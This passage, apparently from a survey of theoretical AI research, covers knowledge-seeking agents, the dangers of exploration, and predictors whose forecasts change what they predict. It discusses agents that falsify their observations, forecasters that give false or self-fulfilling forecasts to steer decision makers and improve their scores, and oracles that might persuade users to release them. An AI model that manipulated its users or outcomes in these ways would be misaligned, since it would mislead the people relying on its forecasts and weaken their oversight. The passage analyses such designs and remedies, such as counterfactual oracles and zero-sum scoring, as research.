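The agent also has a reason to protect its code, because it must keep choosing its actions intelligently to learn. Ring and Orseau argue that this does not turn it into a survival agent. They consider a related agent that gets a point for each observation it failed to predict. This agent must stay intact to score, but it must also find observations it fails to predict. It can't retreat to a safe place and falsify its readings, as the prediction-seeking agent might.

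### Knowledge and noise

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares three utilities, including Ring and Orseau's. Let ξ be the agent's mixture and $w_\nu$ the current weight of hypothesis ν. The table shows each agent's utility and its expected value for the next observation $o$.

| Agent | Utility | Expected value for one observation |
|---|---|---|
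| Square | $-\xi(h)$ | $-\sum_o \xi(o)^2$ |
| Shannon | $-\log_2\xi(h)$ | $-\sum_o \xi(o)\log_2\xi(o)$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | Fall in the entropy of the weights $w$ | $\sum_\nu w_\nu D(\nu\,\Vert\,\xi)$ |

The Square agent comes from Ring and Orseau. The Shannon agent's utility is its total surprise, whose expected value is the entropy of its predictions about what it will see. The Kullback–Leibler agent's utility is information gain. The expected information gain measures how far the predictions of the individual hypotheses diverge from those of the mixture, so it is zero when all the hypotheses agree.

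An observation can be hard to predict because the agent does not know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis itself involves chance. The entropy of the observation, $H(\xi)$, is the sum of these two parts:

$$H(\xi)=\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu D(\nu\,\Vert\,\xi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The Shannon agent seeks the whole sum, while the Kullback–Leibler agent seeks only the uncertainty.

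In the example of the lamp and radio that always go on and off together, suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that one switch feeds both, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the radio's current runs through the lamp's bulb. While both are on, the agent can keep watching, unscrew the bulb to see whether the radio goes silent, or toss a fair coin.

| Action | Square | Shannon, in bits | Kullback–Leibler, in bits |
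|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscrew the bulb | −0.82 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Toss the coin | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents toss the coin. A longer horizon does not change this, because they can toss the coin at every step and any step spent on the bulb yields less utility. They never find out how the radio works. The Kullback–Leibler agent unscrews the bulb at once. It then has nothing left to learn from any of the three actions, so it is indifferent between them.

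If the two hypotheses had equal weight, unscrewing the bulb would also be worth 1 bit to the Shannon agent, so it might unscrew the bulb once. But every later coin toss would still be worth 1 bit, so the agent would spend the rest of its time tossing the coin.

What counts as noise depends on the hypotheses the agent considers. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs. If an agent considers only deterministic programs, every coin toss is evidence about which program it lives in. The noise term is then always zero, and the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents have the same expected utility for each observation. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignores the coin only if its hypotheses include one in which the coin is random.

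### What the theorems guarantee

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) places the knowledge-seeking agent halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. It acts, which Solomonoff's predictor does not, but unlike AIXI it does not need a teacher to define its rewards. Orseau proves that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that, with probability 1, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value achievable from its current position.

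According to *AIXIjs* (2017), the Square and Shannon agents are asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments, but both can fail in stochastic ones, because a rich enough source of noise stops them exploring. The Kullback–Leibler agent is asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments too, as measured by its own utility.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduce the Kullback–Leibler agent for any countable set of stochastic hypotheses, including all computable ones. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

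This result is much stronger than the convergence of Solomonoff's predictor, which concerns only the observations that actually arrive. A neighbour who only watches the lamp and radio can predict both perfectly without knowing what unscrewing the bulb would do. The Kullback–Leibler agent has a reason to find out, because an experiment has positive expected information gain whenever two hypotheses with substantial weight predict different results for it. Once no plan has any expected information gain, the remaining hypotheses must predict the same results for every plan.

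The Kullback–Leibler agent acquires knowledge that the prediction-seeking agent has a reason not to seek. The prediction-seeking agent can stay in the constant room and never learn what is behind the other doors. The Kullback–Leibler agent leaves the constant room because it has nothing to learn there, and it leaves the coin room once it knows that the coin is fair.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the MIRI interview, Orseau contrasts this with an agent that aims to predict all possible futures. Such an agent might jump into a trap where it observes the same thing whatever it does, because it could then predict everything. An agent that seeks information assigns no value to jumping, since it would learn nothing afterwards.

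This protection is limited when the agent is unsure whether something is a trap. Suppose a red switch has a 10 per cent chance of permanently cutting off the agent's sensors and otherwise does nothing. Pressing it would reveal whether it is a trap, an expected gain of 0.47 bits. Suppose the agent could also learn 5 bits from other, harmless experiments within its horizon.

| Plan | Expected information, in bits |
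|---|---|
| Never press the switch | 5.00 |
| Press it first | 0.47 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.97 |
| Press it last | 5 + 0.47 = 5.47 |

The agent presses the switch only once it has nothing else to learn, because it values its sensors only for the information they provide. If harmless experiments worth 1 bit each never ran out, it would never press the switch.

### Choosing experiments by expected information

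The idea of choosing actions for the information they are expected to provide is much older than these agents. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by the expected reduction in the entropy of one's beliefs about an unknown quantity. Statisticians now call this approach Bayesian experimental design.

For example, suppose an electrician knows that a wire has a break in one of eight sections, all equally likely. Testing whether current reaches the end of the first section gives an expected 0.54 bits of information, because the answer is probably yes. Testing at the midpoint gives 1 bit. The electrician starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, so three tests that each halve the number of possible sections are enough to find the break.

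Lindley's electrician has a particular question and a list of possible tests, whereas the Kullback–Leibler agent is trying to learn about its whole environment, and each of its actions is an experiment that may change which experiments are possible later. The agent therefore has to plan ahead. For example, fetching a key may reveal nothing in itself, but it is the best first step if the key opens a box of papers. An agent that chose each action for its immediate information would not fetch the key.

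Information gain measures how much an agent's beliefs change, regardless of whether they move towards the truth. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a test identifies the true one 90 per cent of the time. Whatever the test shows, the agent becomes 90 per cent confident in one hypothesis and gains 0.53 bits. One time in ten that hypothesis is false, but the agent receives the same reward. Rewarding only changes towards the truth would require already knowing which hypothesis is true.

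The measure also does not depend on how general the knowledge is. The agent is rewarded for learning facts it did not know, so a law of nature is worth no more than a telephone directory that takes the same number of bits to describe. Suppose one lamp follows a 50-bit rule, while another repeats an arbitrary list of 1,000 states. Learning the rule is worth about 50 bits and learning the list about 1,000, so an agent with enough time has far more to gain from the list. A general theory still helps the agent decide where to look, because it indicates where little is left to learn.

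### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of all three agents in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. Each agent could observe only its reward and which of the four adjacent tiles were walls. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step. The knowledge-seeking agents did not try to maximise reward, but they could observe it. The agents planned 6 steps ahead by sampling possible futures, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. They scored each knowledge-seeking agent by how much of the maze it had explored.

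The results depended on what the agents knew at the start. In one version they knew the layout of the maze, and the dispenser's location was all they had to learn. Once they found it, only the payouts were unpredictable, with an entropy of 0.81 bits per step, and the Square and Shannon agents stayed to observe them. The Kullback–Leibler agent had nothing left to learn, so it moved at random and explored slightly more of the maze than the other two.

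In the other version, the agents did not know the layout either, and they estimated the contents of each tile separately. All three explored more because there was more to learn, but the Kullback–Leibler agent now explored much more than the other two. In one illustrated run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. It had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440, whereas approximate versions of the reward-seeking AIXI effectively stopped exploring at around step 150.

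Even then the Kullback–Leibler agent kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited. Its model allowed any open tile to be a dispenser that rarely gives a reward, so every visit without a reward slightly changed its estimate for that tile. How long such an agent keeps seeking information from a place therefore depends on which possibilities its designers included in its model.

Aslanides and colleagues also describe a tile designed to trap the Square and Shannon agents. It shows random symbols from an alphabet so large that each symbol is less probable than anything else the agent expects to see. With 1,024 equally likely symbols, the tile would provide 10 bits of surprise at every step, while the four wall sensors can provide at most 4. The dispenser in the first version of the experiment had only two outcomes, but it still trapped the agents because they had nothing else to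 find out.

The sampling method requires a known range of possible utilities, but the Shannon agent's utility, surprise, has no upper limit, so the researchers had to set an arbitrary one. They could calculate rough limits for the other two agents.

### Computability

The mazes are small because the ideal agents, like AIXI, are impossible to run. For entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents with a finite horizon, a known procedure eventually settles on actions within any chosen margin of the best, but, as with Solomonoff's predictor, there is no general way to tell when it has settled. The known procedure for finding exactly optimal actions also needs an oracle that determines which programs halt.

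A related difficulty comes from programs that stop printing, which make the mixture's probabilities add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two hypotheses that only one action can distinguish, and show that knowledge-seeking agents may fail to seek knowledge unless the probabilities are rescaled. The Shannon agent can go wrong because it counts an observation with probability one half as one bit of surprise, even when the missing half is the probability of no observation.

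*QKSA* (2023) extends the idea to a quantum knowledge-seeking agent, whose general task is to model an unknown environment.

### Curiosity in the service of reward

Researchers have also used information-seeking to improve on AIXI, which may explore too little to find the best course of action. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent called BayesExp that normally maximises reward but switches to the Kullback–Leibler agent's policy for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a gradually falling threshold. BayesExp's long-run average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including stochastic ones.

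*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces another such agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. With a bounded horizon, its performance approaches the best possible at every step, not just on average.

Until recently, all the agents with established guarantees of this kind kept an explicit model of the environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present an agent without one, which instead predicts the total reward that will follow each action. They prove that its performance comes within a chosen margin of the best possible, provided that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. A Kullback–Leibler agent still needs such a model, because its reward is defined by changes in its beliefs about the environment.

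### The hazards of exploration

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Of the four agents they compare, only this one seeks to learn about the environment itself, and only this one behaves as its designers intended when it can falsify its observations. In the MIRI interview, Orseau adds that such an agent avoids the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting what it already knows, because exploring is its goal. He discusses noise and traps as possible threats to the agent's own learning, but not how its experiments might affect anyone else.

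Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that thorough exploration is dangerous for agents that seek reward. They consider agents with the strongest guarantee, which approach optimal performance in every computable environment, and assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Such an agent will, with probability 1, cause any event that it remains able to cause. It will therefore either destroy itself or lose any real opportunity to do so, which they call incapacitation.

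The proof uses the fact that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Suppose it has jumped off a roof *n* times without harm or benefit. There is a computable world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which jump *n* + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that gave up jumping would do badly in that world, so its guarantee requires it to keep jumping. If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of killing it, its chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 1 in 23,000.

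AIXI avoids this because it can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 50 per cent chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown minute and 1 from then on. Each minute's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous minute's. Trying the uncertain button at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the button has still given nothing after 100 minutes, another try lowers the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

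A Kullback–Leibler agent would keep pressing the uncertain button until that button produced a reward. Each failure rules out another possible minute for the reward, while pressing the other button gives the agent no information. The agent ignores the reward it loses by doing this. It would behave the same way if each press did damage that it could already predict.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to pure knowledge-seekers, because it concerns agents that approach optimal reward. BayesExp and Inq explore like the Kullback–Leibler agent, but they must try everything to meet their guarantees. A pure knowledge-seeker is safer in that it can refuse a dangerous experiment to preserve its chance of learning from others, as it did with the red switch while harmless experiments remained. But it can avoid only the dangers it has some reason to expect, and some may come without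 warning.

The knowledge-seeking agent is also safe only for itself. Its only reason not to burn down a house is the information it could gain from the house intact. It might study the house first, but once it had learned enough, it would rather find out how the house burns than leave it alone. Ring and Orseau are right that the agent is hard to satisfy with false observations, which is an advantage over the prediction-seeking agent. But they recommend it because it behaves as designed, and the design gives no weight to anything except knowledge.

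Cohen and colleagues instead use information gain to decide when an agent should defer to a mentor, such as a human. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor choose its actions for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. During exploration it is only as safe as the mentor, and it may never discover what the mentor would not try.

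## Predictions that change what they predict

The agents discussed so far influence their observations by pressing buttons, walking through doors or rewriting their readings. An agent that can do none of these things can still change what it observes if people read its forecasts and respond to them. The simplest case is an agent whose only action is to publish a forecast.

### The petrol station

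Each morning the agent announces a probability *p* that a petrol station will run dry that day. Drivers who hear a high number hurry to fill their tanks, so the probability that the station really runs dry is

$$f(p)=0.2+0.6p.$$

A forecast is true if it equals the probability that results from announcing it. Here that requires *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, whose only solution is *p* = 0.5.

The agent's only aim is a low expected quadratic penalty, which has two parts:

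$$\mathbf{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big]=\big(p-f(p)\big)^2+f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big).$$

The first part measures how false the forecast is. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who knew the true probability.

| Announced *p* | Resulting probability | Penalty for falsehood | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
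| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total equals 0.25 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5)², so the true forecast, 0.5, is the worst one the agent can make. The agent announces 0 or 1, which are equally good. Either forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the total, but it also pushes the event towards certainty, which subtracts 0.09.

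Other scores have the same effect. An agent scored on correct guesses is right half the time if it announces 0.5 and 80 per cent of the time if it announces 1. The log score gives an infinite penalty for certainty that proves wrong, so an agent with that score avoids announcing 0 or 1. It announces about 0.835 (or 0.165), which makes the true probability about 0.70 (or 0.30). Its expected penalty is then 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for truthfully announcing 0.5. The quadratic and log scores are both strictly proper, but a strictly proper score guarantees honesty only when the report does not affect the outcome.

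### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish two things one might want from such a prediction. Let $L(p,q)$ be the expected penalty for announcing $p$ when the event has probability $q$. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest penalty once we take its own effect into account:

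$$p_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_p L\big(p,f(p)\big).$$

A forecast is performatively stable if it has the lowest penalty on the outcomes it causes, with those outcomes held fixed:

$$p_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_p L\big(p,f(p_{\text{stable}})\big).$$

Under a strictly proper score, if an event's probability is fixed, the best forecast is that probability. A stable forecast $p$ is therefore a fixed point of $f$, meaning that $f(p)=p$, so it matches the event's probability once the forecast has been made. In the petrol example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. A prediction-maximising agent that understands its own influence looks for the optimal forecast.

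Repeated retraining can lead to the stable forecast, the one that matches the frequency it causes. Suppose that a simple program announces 1 for some weeks, and its owners then replace that forecast with the frequency they observed and keep repeating the process. The forecasts are 1, 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 and so on, with each step closing 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 0.5. Retraining ends at the stable forecast because each round takes the latest outcomes as given and never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would have caused.

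Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For the quadratic penalty and a linear response, the slope of the response must be between −1 and 1. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak. With the petrol station's slope of 0.6, the stable and optimal models are as far apart as they could be.

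Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Those methods suit somebody who cares only about the size of the loss, but the stable forecast is more useful to somebody deciding whether to buy petrol today.

### How false the best forecast can be

A little calculus shows how far an accuracy maximiser departs from the truth. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in *p* leaves the expected quadratic penalty unchanged, which gives

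$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

The error in the agent's report equals the slope of $f$, which measures the agent's influence, times the report's distance from one half. If drivers respond more weakly, so that $f(p)=0.56+0.2p$, a forecast of 0.7 would match the probability it produces. The forecast that scores best is about 0.767, which makes the real probability about 0.713. The agent exaggerates by 5 points because it gains more from making the event slightly more predictable than it loses from the inaccurate report.

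The equation also shows why honesty is rarely optimal. A true forecast can satisfy it only if the agent has no influence at that point or the forecast is exactly one half. At the petrol station, 0.5 satisfies the equation but is the worst report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove more general versions in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For every strictly proper score, there are cases with exactly one true forecast in which a false one scores better, even though the outcome's probability changes by less than the forecast does. If the function relating the forecast to the outcome's probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a true forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. Chan (2022) had already shown in a narrower model, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*,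 that proper scores can reward manipulation.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, for a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the report's error is at most half the slope of the response. With linear responses, the worst-case error equals this limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the report can be off by 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes the worst-case error shrinks, because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that even extreme reports become nearly accurate.

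A simulation of forecasts over five outcomes generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best report in 948 of them. On average, that report was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A quarter of the reports were more than 0.138 away. The responses were invented and often gave the forecaster great influence, so the figures are weak evidence of how false real forecasts would be.

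One remedy is to change the score. If the event has only two outcomes and the slope of the response has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like with a score whose penalty for a small misstatement grows exponentially with *p*. At the petrol station, a penalty that grows as $e^{60p}$ leads the agent to announce 0.525, and the true probability is then 0.515. But the penalty for the same misstatement is about 22,000 times as large near two thirds as near one half. A person would be unlikely to accept such a contract, and a trained model might learn to predict well only where the penalties are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalties must vary exponentially in any score that achieves this accuracy.

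The remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any proper scoring rule, outcomes can respond to the prediction in ways that make every score-maximising report inaccurate by at least some minimum amount. When the prediction has only a weak influence on outcomes, this minimum is at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

### When retraining fails

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which an event is certain to happen if its forecast probability is at most one half, and certain not to happen otherwise. If the forecaster is retrained on the latest outcome each time, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and every one is completely wrong.

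Farina and Perdomo show that a mixture of forecasts can still be stable. They use no-regret algorithms, which in the long run do about as well as the best single forecast would have done on the same outcomes. One such algorithm announces the average of all outcomes so far. In the example, starting from 0, it announces 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, while the event alternately happens and fails to happen. The forecasts approach one half, the event happens half the time, and no constant forecast would have done better on that record than one half. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture of forecasts from any no-regret algorithm becomes stable in this sense, however the world responds. This is a weaker guarantee, since each day's forecast is still false and only the average is right.

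Mixtures also avoid the computational difficulty of finding a single stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the influence exceeds the limit for convergence even slightly, finding such a model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient method. This holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response.

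In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies strong influence in a setting like the petrol station, where a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and places videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video gets 2 minutes of viewing on its merits and another 1.5 minutes for every minute predicted. Starting from a prediction of 0, repeated retraining produces predictions of 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25 minutes, and they continue to grow without limit. If the platform's owners add the square of the prediction to the penalty, the predictions settle at 4 minutes.

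With the added penalty, the platform predicts 4 minutes for a video that people watch for 8. If the influence is equally strong for all videos, every prediction is too low by the same factor, so the ranking by merit, which is the useful signal, is still correct.

Hardt also shows how to find the true forecast without waiting for retraining to converge. The petrol forecasts 1, 0.8 and 0.68 fall first by 0.2 and then by 0.12. Dividing the second fall by the first gives the strength of the feedback, 0.6. The part of the probability that does not depend on the forecast is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the true forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This calculation works only if the probability responds linearly to the forecast, and in the same way each round.

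### Several true forecasts

Honesty does not settle what to announce when several forecasts would come true. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run, given the forecast *p*, is

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Announcing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes the probability of a run equal to that forecast. The expected quadratic penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so an agent restricted to these three forecasts has no preference between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of a run. Without that restriction, the agent announces that a run is certain, which makes the probability 94.6 per cent and gives the lowest available expected penalty, 0.054. Retraining converges to 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it is above, so the first forecast determines how likely a run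 becomes.

The exponential score also leaves a choice among several nearly true reports, and it favours the one with the highest *p*. If *p* is the probability of a run, the agent picks the forecast near 0.9. If the designers instead apply the score to the probability of no run, the agent picks the forecast near 0.1. The designers can therefore steer the agent to the better outcome, but only if they know in advance which outcome they want.

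The online essay *Predictors as Agents* describes what an accuracy maximiser might do with many such choices. Bob suspects his colleague Alice and consults a predictor. If it forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Since either forecast would come true, the predictor announces whichever future is simpler to predict. In the extreme case, the predictor finds a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave in some simple and terrible way. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a speech exists, but argues that a rich environment probably offers very many self-fulfilling forecasts.

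The essay now opens with a retraction. Suppose a model announces future A 70 per cent of the time and future B 30 per cent. A then happens 70 per cent of the time, so the model already matches its data, and training does not push it to announce B more often, even if B is easier to predict. The retraction covers ordinary training, but not an agent that compares its possible announcements by their expected accuracy, which would still choose B.

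*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that a separate part of the system, rather than the predictor, select among the self-consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit. Accuracy then no longer determines which forecast is selected, but somebody has to write criteria that cover every case.

### Forecasts conditional on a decision

Many forecasts affect the world only through a decision that somebody bases on them. A forecaster can then give a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of an epidemic. Suppose a forecast of many infections leads to distancing rules that prevent them, and a forecast of few leads to no rules and many infections. No single forecast is then true, but the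 conditional forecast "many without the rules, few with them" is true whatever the government does. Boeken et al. prove that a true conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the decision.

When a forecaster predicts the outcome of each possible decision, only the prediction for the decision actually taken can be checked, and this can reward false forecasts. In an example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010), a manager must choose between project A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and project B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports both numbers truthfully, the manager chooses A and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, the manager chooses B, the expected penalty falls to 0.1875, and nobody finds out that the claim about A was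 false.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the care and 20 per cent with it. If the predictor gives a single number, it scores best by reporting exactly 70 per cent, so the hospital withholds the care. If it gives conditional forecasts, it scores best by reporting 90 per cent without the care and an even higher risk with it, instead of the true 20 per cent. The hospital again withholds the care. This improves the predictor's score because these patients' deaths without the care are easier to predict than their survival with it.

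Othman and Sandholm proved that no score for a single forecaster solves this problem if the score treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues extended this result to more general ways of responding to a forecast. In some of their cases, the forecaster gains by lying even about the option the decision maker takes.

Two older solutions have serious drawbacks. The decision maker can sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested, but a hospital cannot withhold care at random to give its forecaster a reason to be honest. The decision maker can instead reward the forecaster for good results, but this requires a complete measure of how good a result is, and the forecaster's goal is then no longer accuracy.

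### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson instead proposes asking two or more forecasters and scoring each by how much better it predicted than the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's penalty minus its own. The manager takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each project, then chooses the project whose forecast is better.

| First forecaster (A, B) | Second forecaster (A, B) | Project chosen | First forecaster's expected score |
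|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | A | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.25 | B | −0.42 |

A forecaster no longer gains by steering the manager to the more predictable project, because doing so lowers both forecasters' penalties by the same amount. If both forecasters understate project A's prospects, as in the second row, either can gain 0.09 by reporting them truthfully. If one of them overstates project B's prospects, the other gains from the mistake.

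Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the manager takes the best option and the forecasts about that option are true, though forecasts about the other options may be somewhat false. He also proves that no other kind of score that treats outcomes alike can achieve this, so the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that the decision maker keeps to the rule even when forecasts conflict. The options must also be specific enough that the forecaster can't influence the details left open. For example, somebody who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the forecaster room to influence which dish they order. Very detailed options make a long list, but Hudson shows that one can search it by repeated halving, so 1,000 options need only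 about ten comparisons.

He tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training let the networks exploit their influence on which action was chosen. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions that were taken. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the simulated user's results stopped improving. For networks trained with zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving.

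In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same network removed this behaviour faster than training that only took away the reward for steering. The versions differed only because the software randomly switched off some of their neurons, so this was a mild test of the assumption about shared knowledge. Hudson suggests studying forecasters with different information in further work.

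Boeken and colleagues offer a remedy that needs only one forecaster. They penalise the error in the forecast but not the uncertainty that would remain if the forecast were correct. Suppose the agent announces a probability of 1 for each of 100 petrol stations like the one above, and 80 run dry. The squared difference between 1 and 0.8 is 0.04. They subtract a small correction for chance variation, 0.8 × 0.2/99, which leaves 0.038. An agent scored this way announces 0.5, for which the expected penalty is zero. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and decision, so it cannot score a forecast of a unique event. It also does not punish the lie about project A. It removes the reward for steering, but it gives all three true forecasts of the bank run the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

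### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the influence itself. They consider an oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions, and assume the worst about it, namely that some answer would manipulate its users into setting it free. Their counterfactual oracle gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases the oracle gets zero and is switched off before anybody looks. If $E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $o$ the answer and $F$ the quantity in question, the reward is

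$$R=E\cdot S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper score. Whenever the oracle can earn anything, its answer has no readers and so no influence. Its best answer is therefore its honest estimate of what will happen if nobody reads it.

That estimate can be wrong when people do read it. Suppose the petrol station has a 30 per cent chance of running dry on a day without a published forecast. The oracle announces 30 per cent, drivers respond, and the chance rises to 38 per cent.

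Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this loss of accuracy with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published prediction, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publication changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its answers, but not when the answers were public. The formula implies that a perfectly trained oracle's public predictions would always be too low, by 30 per cent of the profit the company would have earned without publication. A self-consistent prediction for the company above would be 10.5, but nothing in its training would lead the oracle to give that answer.

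The gap between what a counterfactual oracle predicts and what actually happens can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that help them prevent those dangers. An oracle that had to be right about the world after its warning would have a reason not to give an effective one. A counterfactual oracle can instead describe the disaster that would follow if nobody listened.

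The design has practical drawbacks too. If erasures happen once in 100 questions, the oracle learns from only one answer in 100, and the users lose that answer. The question must have a result that a machine can check even when nobody has acted on the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. The users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

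Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This may stop the oracle from using an answer to persuade its users to release it, but it does little against self-fulfilling forecasts. At the petrol station, a list of only 0 and 1 would allow the two reports the accuracy maximiser prefers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking such an oracle any question where giving an unlikely answer could make that answer likely.

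Later proposals avoid real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the imagined world the agent plans in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI what would happen if its output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. If that supposition contradicts what the AI has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer could count as valid. The proposal therefore adds a second copy of the AI to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm. But people will act on that judgement, so it is also a forecast conditional on a decision. If the second copy were an accuracy maximiser, it would have the same incentive to steer their decision as the forecaster with the two projects.

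## Does training for prediction produce an agent that pursues it?

The forecasters in the previous section compare the announcements they could make and choose the one with the best expected score. Few real predictors are designed this way. Engineers usually start with a program that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly change them so that the program would have predicted past data better. This process selects a program because it predicted well, which does not imply that the program chooses its outputs in order to make its predictions accurate.

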